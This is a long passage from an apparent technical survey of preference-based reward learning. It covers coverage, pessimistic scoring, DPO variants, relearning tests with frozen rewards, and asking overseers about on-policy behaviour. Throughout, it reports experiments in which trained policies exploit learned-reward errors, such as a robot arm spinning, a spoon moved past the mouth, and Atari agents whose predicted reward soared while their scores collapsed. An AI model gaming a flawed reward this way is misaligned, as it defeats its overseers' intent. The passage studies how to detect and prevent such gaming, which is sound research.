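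| Action | In the story | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vacuum the study | [1, 1, 0] | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | Drive about the study, suction off | [1, 0, 0] | −1 | n |
| 3 | Wait in the living room | [0, 0, 0] | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Vacuum the living room | [0, 1, 0] | 0.1 | 0 |

The overseer makes $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ between actions 1 and 2 and one between actions 2 and 3. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so those comparisons give information only about the weight on suction. Actions 2 and 3 differ only in the first feature, so only one answer gives any information about the study.

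The overseer answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it can make honest mistakes. Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1 point, but the overseer prefers it with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. Suppose it does. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable, and a higher weight for the study makes this lone answer more probable. The fit therefore raises that weight until it reaches the limit set by Zhu and colleagues, under which the squares of the weights may sum to at most 4. With many comparisons, the weight of suction settles near its true value of 0.1, and the weight of the study comes out at about 1.36 instead of −1. The learned rewards of the four actions are then about 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.1. The robot vacuums the study and receives a true reward of −0.9 when it could have received 0.1, so its regret is 1.

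More data of the same kind don't help. Actions 1 and 4 differ only in the first feature, so any positive weight on the study puts action 1 above action 4, and action 2 above action 3. The robot then ends up in the study and loses at least 1. It avoids this only when almost every comparison in a small sample favours action 1, so that the limit on the weights pushes the study's weight below zero, which happens at most about 2% of the time. Expected regret therefore stays above 0.26 whether the overseer answers ten questions or ten million. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1. Their written argument covers $n$ above 500 and multiplies the chance of the misleading answer by a safety factor of one half. Smaller $n$ can be checked by hand.

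Meanwhile, every measure based on the queries improves as $n$ grows. The error of 2.36 in the study's weight affects one comparison in $n$, so it adds about $5.6/n$ to the average squared error, or 0.011 at $n=500$ and 0.00056 at $n=10{,}000$. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth when they measure the error over the queried differences. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the error on the data shrank but the policy did not become good. A test on held-back comparisons would also miss the error, since only about one in $n$ would concern the study.

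### Coverage of directions

The data cover differences between features, which are directions in feature space, so counting how often each action appears would be misleading in this example. Action 1 is in all comparisons but one, yet the reward model overrates it by more than 2 points. The overseer never sees action 4, so its ratio of probabilities is infinite, but the data determine its reward relative to waiting very well, because vacuuming the living room differs from waiting there in the same way that vacuuming the study differs from driving around it.

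Zhu and colleagues collect the queried differences in a matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\phi'_i)(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^{\top}$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ are the features of the two actions in comparison $i$. The coverage coefficient of a policy with average features $\phi_\pi$ is the length of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi_\pi$. In the example, $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries $1/n$ for the study and $(n-1)/n$ for suction, so the coefficient along a single feature is one over the square root of the share of comparisons that test it. For action 4 this is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, or 1.001 when $n$ is 500. Zhu and colleagues give this value without the square root, which makes no practical difference. For action 1, which also involves the study, the coefficient is 22.4.

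If just eleven of the comparisons had set action 2 against action 3, the majority of the answers would have misled the reward model about 5% of the time instead of 27%. One can also use the matrix to find the comparison that would help most, and exploration schemes with provable guarantees choose their queries on this principle.

The good coverage of action 4 depends on the assumption that rewards add up across features. Under that assumption, suction is worth the same in every room, so the overseer's answers from the study also apply to the living room. If suction were harmful only near a jigsaw, those answers would give no information about the living room, and no comparison in the data could reveal the mistake. An unqueried behaviour may be a new combination of familiar features, as action 4 is, or it may involve a feature that never varied in the data, as switching off the fish tank does.

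### Scoring by the worst case

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a different use of the same data succeeds. It starts from the maximum-likelihood estimate, draws a confidence set around it that contains the true weights with high probability, and scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it. The policy with the highest such score wins. This is pessimism, and for linear rewards the lowest value has a formula:

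$$\hat J_{\text{low}}(\pi)=\hat\theta^{\top}\phi_\pi-f\,\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi_\pi\big\rVert$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate with learned weights $\hat\theta$. The second subtracts the coverage coefficient times a margin $f$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the vacuum cleaner example, after the misleading answer, the true weight of −1 for the study would produce such an answer 27% of the time, so any sensible confidence set includes it. The lowest value of action 1 within that set is therefore −0.9 or lower, although the best estimate is 1.46. Action 3 has no features and scores exactly 0. For action 4 only the weight of suction matters, and with 10,000 comparisons a conventional 95% margin of error on that weight is about 0.04. If the estimate is 0.1, the lowest value is 0.06, and the robot correctly vacuums the living room.

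The general guarantee follows from the three brackets above, with the pessimistic score in place of the learned return. If the confidence set contains the truth, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value, so the last bracket, which did all the damage, can't be positive. Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}n}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi_{\pi^{*}}\big\rVert$$

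where $d$ is the number of features, $c$ a constant and $\gamma$ a number that depends on the range of the rewards. (The full theorem adds a small term for directions that the data don't cover at all.) Four times as many answers halve the bound, provided the coefficient stays the same. The same statement holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the method competes with every policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound as well. Among problems whose coefficient is at most $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a regret below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, once $n$ is large enough. Poor coverage is thus a real cost that better statistics can't remove, and doubling the coefficient calls for four times as many answers.

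The constants can be very large. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Liu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assuming linear rewards, and theirs includes a factor of $(1+e^{R})^{2}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. That factor is about 14 when $R$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. The constants grow this quickly because comparisons reveal little about large gaps in reward. An overseer prefers the better option 99.3% of the time when it leads by 5 points and 99.97% when it leads by 8, and it takes a great many answers to tell these rates apart.

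The result also depends on the method's reference point. Since comparisons reveal only differences, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all features, and as a rule of thumb they recommend the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that would be action 2, which appears in every comparison. Measured from there, vacuuming the living room differs in both features and depends on the lone answer, so its coefficient at $n=500$ rises from 1.001 to 22.4 and the bound no longer shrinks with $n$. The proof avoids this by measuring from zero, which in the story means waiting in the living room. A pessimistic learner is cautious relative to its reference point, so if that point is a bad behavior that the data document well, the learner may stick with it.

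### Pessimism in neural networks

No simple formula gives the lowest value when the reward model is a neural network, so developers must approximate it. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model, as one such approximation, and think their analysis justifies it theoretically. Their reasoning is sound if the queried responses came from the starting model.

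Developers often reuse preference data that other models generated. Rashidinejad and Tian study this case for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly to favour preferred responses more than the starting model does. They construct a choice among three options with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best option is well covered, and a bad one appears in a single comparison, which it wins by luck. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy's reward then falls more than 0.15 short of the best available policy's. This holds for any number of comparisons and any strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, even though the best policy is not far from that model. Several variants of DPO fail in the same way. The penalty limits distance from the starting model, but how far a learned reward can be trusted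 depends on distance from the data.

Liu and colleagues build the pessimism into the training objective instead. Their method looks for the policy that does best under an adversarial reward, chosen to fit the comparisons well while scoring the policy as low as possible. In practice, they implement this as DPO with an extra term for imitating the preferred responses. In their example, three responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and in the only comparison, the first beats the second. Plain DPO minimizes its loss once the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between the first and third, whereas adding the imitation term moves all of it to the first.

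Experiments give these methods mixed support. Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on chatbot benchmarks. Rashidinejad and Tian compared methods using the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 and about 7,000 preference comparisons. After correction for length, DPO won 18.5% of its matches against GPT-4 Turbo, DPO with the imitation term won 18.3%, and another method designed with pessimism in mind won 11.1%. Their own method, POWER, which combines an adversarial reward with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, won 29.6%. On a larger dataset, its lead over DPO shrank to about one point. These benchmarks measure how much a judge likes the answers, and coverage is only one of many things that affect that, so a good score is weak evidence that pessimism helped.

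### What pessimism gives up

A pessimistic robot avoids whatever the data don't cover, including actions that would have been good. With only 100 comparisons, the vacuum cleaner's margin of error on suction is about 0.4. The lowest value of action 4 is then around −0.3, while action 3 still scores 0, so the robot waits in the living room and cleans nothing. It loses only 0.1 by waiting, far less than it would lose over the jigsaw. More comparisons of suction will correct this mistake, but no number of them will stop the robot from wrongly avoiding the study. If somebody has finished the jigsaw and put it away, the study is dirty and safe to clean, but the robot will keep avoiding it and so never find out.

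Queries about the robot's own behaviour don't fix this because they never show the study, so the data still justify the low score that kept the robot out. Pessimism limits the damage from a coverage gap but also tends to preserve the gap.

Poor coverage can also make a good policy worse. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a second problem with three options, in which the starting model already favours the best option but the data barely cover it. That option can lose the comparison it appears in by chance, and training then teaches the model to avoid it. As a result, DPO and several of its variants lose more than 0.1 of true reward with a probability of at least 10%. POWER, which solves the first problem completely, can lose more than 0.2 on the second. The usual guarantees don't rule this out, because they ensure only that the trained model matches the best policy the data cover, and here the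 starting model was better than that.

Rashidinejad and Tian respond with labels that change during training. For pairs that the overseer rarely compared, the label moves quickly towards the model's existing preference, so the model learns little from the comparison. For pairs with many comparisons, the model's preferences converge to the overseer's. In the experiment with the smaller dataset, this raised POWER's win rate from 29.6% to 31.5%. Whether it is an improvement in general depends on whether the starting model or caution deserves more trust where comparisons are sparse, since a starting model that is wrong about the study stays wrong.

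### Assumptions, and the size of the coefficient for language models

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features. For language models, this means training only the last layer of the network and freezing everything below it, but in practice the features change during training. The guarantee also assumes that the overseer's mistakes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the ratings are always distorted in the same direction, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong reward, and pessimism fails. For tasks with many steps, their guarantee also requires knowing which states each policy would lead the agent to.

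Liu and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity, and Ye and colleagues do without a reward function, but both still assume that the true function is among the candidates. If a reward model can't represent "fish", none of its candidates penalises killing them, so the lowest value across the candidates won't be low. Pessimism guards against the uncertainty represented among the candidates, which may not include uncertainty about the fish tank.

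Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is only useful if the coefficient is moderate. Ye and colleagues argue that for language models it "probably explodes". The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-like pieces of text the model produces, so small differences multiply. If one model makes each token only 10% more likely than another, a response of 500 tokens is about $5\times10^{20}$ times as likely. Ye and colleagues cite a training run by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained policy and its starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Ye and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemma model, using the larger to collect data for the smaller. On 15,000 prompts the average KL divergence between them was 456.4, which corresponds to a ratio with 199 digits. The bound multiplies by the square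 root of the coefficient, so with numbers this large it is too loose to be useful for any dataset that people could collect.

Both measurements, however, are of probability ratios, which only set an upper limit on the coefficient for reward differences. If two models give the same advice in different words, the ratio between them can be enormous even though the overseer would rate the answers alike and a decent reward model would score them alike. In the four-action example, the ratio for action 4 was infinite and its coefficient was about 1. The easy way of bounding the coefficient therefore fails for language models, and its actual size remains unknown. Measuring it directly would mean searching all the reward functions that a network can represent for the one that fits the data and errs most about the target. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of uncertainty has no closed-form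 expression for general neural networks, and they use heuristics in their own experiments. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to yield the best policy and that the overseer should keep answering questions while the model trains.

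## Why a well-behaved policy can hide a wrong reward

A reward can be badly wrong and still pass the two usual checks, which are accuracy on held-out comparisons and the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it. Both checks cover mostly the same states the overseer was asked about, so they can miss errors in other states.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner settled early into cleaning the living room and the hall, and the overseer approved. Each new answer from the overseer adjusts the reward model. These adjustments also shift its scores for the study, and there are no clips of the study to correct them. After a month, the reward model scores driving around the study above anything else the robot can do. The robot never receives that score, because its learning algorithm works from what the policy has tried, and a settled policy rarely tries anything new. Then the manufacturer trains a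 second robot from scratch on the same reward model. This robot starts by moving at random, enters the study within the hour and learns to stay there.

The manufacturer has unintentionally run a relearning test, which involves freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it to see whether the intended behaviour returns.

### Two checks, one set of states

Three sums matter here, with $\mu$ for the queries, $e$ for the reward model's error, $R$ for the true reward and $d^{\pi}$ for a policy's visits, as before:

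$$\underbrace{\sum \mu\,e}_{\text{held-out comparisons}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\sum d^{\pi}R}_{\text{watching the policy}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\sum d^{\pi'}e}_{\text{errors a fresh policy }\pi'\text{ meets}}$$

Accuracy on held-out comparisons reflects the first sum. When the queries are clips of the policy in training, $\mu$ is a mixture of the states that policy has visited so far, so the first two sums cover nearly the same states. The second sum doesn't contain the learned reward, so a developer can learn from it that the policy behaves well, but not how the reward model scores the states the policy avoids. The third sum can be large even when the other two look excellent.

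For each reward model, Christiano and colleagues set aside a random share of the overseer's comparisons, about 37%, for validation. They tuned the training so that the loss on this share stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. This guards against memorising the answers, but it can't reveal an error about a state that appears in none of the comparisons, because the validation share comes from the same set of queries.

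Even a state that does appear in the test may barely change the measured accuracy. If it appears in one comparison in 1,000 and the reward model always gets that comparison wrong, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,770 comparisons with a measured accuracy of 96.6% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A developer would need about 130,000 test comparisons to bring two standard errors down to 0.1 points.

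### High accuracy and a robot that spins

Those test figures come from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, and a program with access to the true reward compared them. They trained the reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 new ones, covering every possible pair of 60 new trajectories. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

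| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task). These failures therefore came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor training of the policies.

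In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every trajectory. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference, which is equivalent as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. Moving the spoon past the mouth makes the difference negative, so the learned reward favoured moving it towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, the data contained a slight correlation between fast joints and high reward. The model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but gave the highest score to an arm that folded and then spun far faster than any in the data.

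Validation accuracy did not predict which reward model would train the better policy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models that had less data and scored 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards directly with the true one using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores scale and potential shaping. EPIC averages over a set of transitions chosen by the user. On the transitions in the training data, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers. On the transitions that the trained policies went through, rewards learned from perfect answers were closer. So even a developer who knows the true reward can pick the worse model by measuring distance on the queried states.

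Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving the training data, but performance fell further because the policy also exploited the extra network that estimated the penalty.

In these experiments, the comparisons came from a prepared dataset, and the policy went straight to the states where the reward was wrong, so anyone watching the trained robot would have noticed the problem immediately. The second check fails only when the policy behaves well during training even though the reward is wrong, and demonstrating that requires a different experiment.

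### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran such an experiment on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents learned from human demonstrations and from comparisons of short clips. A program made most of these comparisons using the game's score. The method beat pure imitation in most of the games. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

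The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, which ought to have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the score collapsed, so the new agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

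Nothing in the original runs had revealed this. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true one after successful training. With the simulated overseer, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. During ordinary training, scores sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong. Persistent reward hacking occurred only when feedback had stopped.

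In the Pong experiment that Christiano and colleagues ran a year earlier, the reward model was not trained on the agent's later behaviour because the feedback stopped near the beginning of training. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models trained on comparisons from whole successful runs, but a new agent could still reach states that the successful agent had not visited.

### Eight times the training, a worse reward

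Ibarz and colleagues gave the frozen rewards only half a page in their 2018 paper and did not study what makes the failures more or less likely. McKinney and colleagues did. One of their test environments was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. A program with access to this reward answered the comparisons, making occasional mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model.

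Each run of reward learning had 50 rounds. In each round, the policy trained, the program compared about 40 pairs of the policy's clips, and the reward model adjusted to the answers. McKinney and colleagues varied how much the policy trained between rounds of comparisons. The smallest amount they describe was one million steps in total, or 20,000 per round, and the largest was eight million, or 160,000 per round. Both used 2,000 comparisons.

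For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and froze the resulting rewards. They then trained five new policies on each reward from random starting weights, with the same algorithm and settings as before, and measured the true return of all 50. Training several policies on each of several rewards shows how much the true return varies with the reward and how much with luck in training.

The original policies did better with the larger budget, as expected, but the fresh policies did worse. A developer who judged by the policy in training would have chosen eight million steps and got the less useful reward.

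McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the make-up of the comparison data. In a dataset from an eight-million-step training run, the clips cluster at high true reward because the policy was already running well when most of them were recorded. Clips from a one-million-step run are spread much more evenly from bad to good. Both training runs collect 2,000 evenly spaced comparisons, so the longer one collects only about 250 in its first million steps, while the shorter one collects all 2,000 in that period. A reward model trained on the longer run's data learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it gets little information about how stumbling differs from a first clumsy step forward, which is the distinction needed to train a policy from random weights.

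The original policy learned to stumble forwards under an early version of the reward model and to run under a later one, so it only had to refine its stride under the final version. A fresh policy has to learn all of this from the final version alone.

This explanation is plausible but is still a hypothesis. McKinney and colleagues based it on example datasets and did not, for instance, add comparisons of poor clips to a large-budget run to see whether the fresh policies recovered. A fresh policy's low true return could also have either of two causes. The policy may have found a behaviour that the reward model overrates, as in the Atari games, or it may have got no guidance from the reward model and never learned to run. Their explanation suggests the second, but the true returns they plot are consistent with both.

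### The room the policy avoids

McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, "stay inside", isolates the first kind of failure, a spurious high score. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 and favours staying inside. The reward model learns from 2,500 comparisons. A tenth of these come from random trajectories at the start, and the rest come from a policy that soon spends most of its time inside.

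The world is small enough that McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward directly, without trial and error. A fresh policy's failure therefore can't come from poor exploration or too little training. Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some fresh policies did substantially better than the originals, and almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero.

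The reward model has a separate input for each cell, and nothing in the input shows which cells are neighbours. If no clip contains a cell, training never adjusts the weights attached to it, and its score depends heavily on their random starting values. With some 200 cells outside, a few will score high by chance, and a policy computed over the whole grid will head for the highest-scoring one.

Averaging five reward networks removed the failures. Every fresh policy did at least as well as its original, and the original policies hardly changed. As in the 2017 system, each network trained on its own resample of the answers. McKinney and colleagues used the mean of the rescaled outputs as the reward. They chose the clips for comparison at random, so the ensemble was not used to pick better questions. The five networks agree where the data constrain them and err in different directions elsewhere,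 so their errors there partly cancel.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging several reward networks can help. Suppose a network's scores for 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.7 on average. If five such networks are independent of one another, their mean score for each cell has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, and the highest mean score will be about 1.2. If the best visited cell scores 2, a fresh policy will usually go to an unvisited cell when trained on a single network and stay in the visited cells when trained on the ensemble's mean.

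The calculation depends on the networks' errors being independent. If all five networks learn to reward switching off appliances at midnight, their mean will be as wrong about the fish tank as any one of them. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and less training between queries, which help in small experiments, may not help at a larger scale.

### Where the budget effect did not appear

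McKinney and colleagues also varied the training budget in another small grid, a single empty room of 10 by 10 cells with a reward of 10 in one corner. As the budget grew, fresh policies trained on the learned reward improved along with the originals and then levelled off, doing slightly better than the originals throughout. They did not get worse even after 400,000 steps, when the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward started to grow.

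The suggested reason is that a policy in such a simple world either finds the best behaviour for the current reward in every round or explores too little and learns nothing. In the first case, a fresh policy will find the same behaviour. In the second, reward learning fails completely and obviously. HalfCheetah lies between these extremes. Running well takes long training, so the original policy can have learned skills from earlier versions of the reward that a fresh policy would not learn from the final version.

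The evidence for the budget effect therefore comes from one continuous-control task, with a simple true reward and a simulated overseer. HalfCheetah, the two-room world and three of the Atari games all support the more general claim that an original policy can do well on a reward that fails with fresh policies.

### Reading the reward directly

Developers can also examine the reward model without training anything on it. By doing this, Michaud and colleagues discovered that their goal-square reward depended on whether a goal was visible. Their reward model had an unusually easy task because it learned from an expert policy's transitions, each labeled with the true reward, rather than inferring the reward from comparisons. On such transitions, its output closely matched the true reward.

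They found the difference by first computing how strongly the model's output responded to each pixel in the pictures of the grid before and after a step. The true rule needs the earlier picture to locate the goal, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. The model responded almost entirely to the later picture, which suggested that it was following another rule. They then tested this with pictures built by hand. With the goal removed and the agent elsewhere, the output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was negative.

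Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an Atari game. In Seaquest, the score on the screen changes when the player earns a point, and the reward model responded mostly to the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, too late to be useful, and the model responded mostly to the ball. When they removed the display from Seaquest, the model's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that output still reached a score of 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward in the same conditions.

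Direct inspection can thus find errors before any policy exploits them, but it also raises many false alarms. The goal-square reward failed every hand-built test even though it trained good policies. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods detect when a reward model's output will change, but don't predict whether the change will alter the best policy. Someone also has to think of the right picture to build, and nobody would draw a fish tank to test the household robot's reward model without already suspecting a problem with fish tanks.

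### What a relearning test can miss

A pass in a relearning test shows that a new policy learned to behave well in a particular environment, with a particular algorithm and amount of training. This is stronger evidence about the reward than the original policy's good behaviour, because the new policy learned separately and could have gone wrong at any point in its training.

A few retrainings can all miss a reward error by chance. If 10% of newly trained policies would run into an error, five retrainings will all pass 59% of the time. At 95% confidence, five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and 50 passes with a rate of about 6%. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a failure in a single run, on robot-control tasks where the reward model was frozen once the policy took over from random exploration.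 The policy in that run drove the predicted return far above any achievable true return, and its real performance collapsed. Because only that run was affected, the drop in average performance was small and not statistically significant, so a report of averages alone would have hidden the failure.

The fresh policy is also trained for a limited time, and a longer run may reach states that it did not. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, found that fresh policies did nearly as well as possible on their repaired rewards, except that performance on a blood-glucose task deteriorated with much longer training. Stronger algorithms and larger networks can also reach states that the test policy could not.

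Running the test in the training environment still doesn't cover novel states. A new household robot in the training house encounters no more fish tanks than the first one did. Designers can run the test in a changed environment, as Michaud and colleagues did with their second goal, but passing covers only that change, not the goal-removing object they imagined.

The test can also fail for reasons other than the reward. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though the overseer answered throughout, because random play rarely achieves anything in those games. As with the household robot's misplaced pans, the predicted reward helps to tell whether the policy or the reward model is at fault.

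Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward, so the overseer has to judge the newly trained policy's behaviour, which takes time in addition to training. Even a failed test is useful, because the overseer's judgements provide new answers about states that the earlier queries missed.

### Keeping the policy and discarding the reward

A manufacturer whose robot cleans floors well might not care that the reward model is wrong, since it can delete the model and keep the policy. McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who needs only a passable policy in the exact training environment. But they say such a method should be described as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as an aid, and not as learning a reward.

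The reply holds as long as the policy never trains again. If a finished robot has no reason to enter the study, the reward model's errors about the study can't affect it. The policy may still behave badly in unfamiliar places, but repairing the deleted reward model would not change that. This case is narrow, however, because developers often keep reward models to reuse them. A new gripper, a larger network or a better learning algorithm may require a new policy, and the old reward model is the obvious choice for training it.

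Language model developers routinely reuse reward models that others have published for download. In *RewardBench 2*, an accuracy test for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot called Tulu 3, against 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. It scored 54.1 before this training, and a version trained directly on preferences scored 60.3.

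Malik and colleagues found that a chatbot performed about as well as the directly trained version when its reward model came from the same model family and had trained on similar prompts. This held for reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, so higher accuracy made little difference. The chatbot did much worse when the reward model was built on a different starting network or trained on different prompts, and some of the most accurate reward models often brought no improvement. The starting network had the strongest effect. This fits the idea that a reward model's scores on inputs unlike its training data depend on how its network extrapolates, although they did not isolate the cause.

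They also used 113 reward models for a weaker form of optimization, picking the best of 16 responses to each prompt. Accuracy predicted success well in this setting, with a correlation of 0.87. Picking the best of 16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient relative to the starting model's own responses can't exceed 16, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. A reward model that is good enough for choosing among a few responses may therefore still be unsafe to train against.

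Other recent work agrees that the usual accuracy figures can mislead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, while training applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and reports a closer match between the two when the benchmark suits the task. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with a successful model's recipe rather than download the finished model.

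Training the original policy further against a frozen reward model carries the same risk as training a new one from scratch. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a policy that kept training against a frozen reward model in a small gridworld about watering tomatoes. Its observed return rose well above what the true reward allows, while its true performance dropped.

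## Asking about whatever the current policy does

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only after the overseer had stopped answering. This suggests that a strong reply to the worry about unqueried states is to keep asking the overseer about whatever the policy currently does. A reward error harms a policy's performance only if the policy visits the states where the error occurs, and questions about the policy's current behavior would show the overseer those same states.

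### How exploitation exposes an error

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a high score to evenings on which the household robot leaves a pan on a lit stove. If the overseer keeps rating random evenings, the error should correct itself as follows:

1. The robot leaves a pan on the flame by chance and receives a high predicted reward.
2. The learning algorithm makes that behaviour more likely.
3. Stove evenings take up a growing share of the clips.
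4. The overseer sees one and rates it badly.
5. The reward model adjusts to the answer and lowers its score for such evenings.
6. The learning algorithm makes the behaviour rare again.

Asking about what the current policy does can make the same number of questions far more likely to reveal the error. Suppose each round of training lasts 1,000 evenings and the overseer rates ten of them at random. Stove evenings start at one in 10,000, and their share doubles every round. After ten rounds the robot has had about 102 stove evenings, and the overseer has rated one of them on average. After twelve rounds the share has reached 20%, and the chance that the overseer has still rated none is below 2%. If the overseer had instead rated all 120 evenings at the start, the chance of seeing the stove would have been only about 1.2%.

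The harm done before the correction depends on the share of evenings the overseer rates. If each evening has a probability $q$ of being rated, the robot makes an average of $(1-q)/q$ unrated visits to the state before the first rated one, however rare the state is. With $q=0.01$ the average is 99, and in one case in twenty the number is about 300 or more. If an answer from the tenth round then takes two more rounds to reach the reward model, the robot has another 307 stove evenings in the meantime. A single answer may also be mistaken, or too weak to change the network's score by much.

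These visits use only computing time in a simulator, but in a real kitchen they would mean about a hundred unattended flames before anyone objected. If a single visit can cause a disaster, even a prompt answer from the overseer comes too late.

### Which states the questions reach

Whether an error in a rare state gets corrected depends on the direction of the error. If the reward model overrates the lit stove, training makes evenings with a lit stove common, and the overseer sees them. If the reward model only fails to penalise the unattended pan, training gives the policy no reason to seek it out. Those evenings stay rare and most batches of questions miss them, but some still occur in customers' homes. If the reward model underrates a state, that state drops out of the clips, so the robot misses something useful but doesn't do anything bad.

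This approach has its greatest advantage in states that the robot can reach only later in training. Nobody has to foresee the half-glued chair in the workshop, because clips of the workshop start to appear when the robot learns to turn the key. But the overseer must still be answering questions at that point, and must rate enough evenings to see the chair before the robot breaks too many chairs.

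This method can't cover novel states unless designers continue it during deployment by asking customers about what the robot did. But in deployment, the robot's visits to those states have real consequences. If customers rate 1% of evenings, the robot switches off an average of 99 tanks before anyone rates an evening that involved one.

### Questions that help the policy in training

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* for queries about the current policy's behavior, because such queries save the overseer's time. Many robot-learning systems store past experience in a replay buffer and draw their queries from it. PEBBLE, a widely used system of this kind, can select pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement, but earlier studies found that pairs chosen this way often did little better than random ones.

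Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the selected clips often show things the policy no longer does. Answers about them may improve the reward model's average accuracy over all states, but they do little to improve the current policy. They call this mismatch query-policy misalignment and illustrate it with a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer answers a question about harming people. The answer doesn't help the robot grasp anything, so by their standard the question is wasted, though it might be the most valuable one for anyone worried about the robot's later behaviour.

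In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, and the overseer answered eight comparisons in total. Both random selection and selection by disagreement often picked clips from places where the current policy no longer went. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its recent behaviour. The reward it learned from those clips penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it guided the agent towards the goal.

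QPA picks pairs of clips at random from the latest trajectories, the last ten in most tasks. These clips are only nearly on-policy, because strictly on-policy queries would require fresh runs of the current policy for every batch of questions. QPA also takes half the experience used to train the policy's value estimates from those same trajectories, and it trains the reward model on 20 shorter pairs cut from each pair the overseer has compared.

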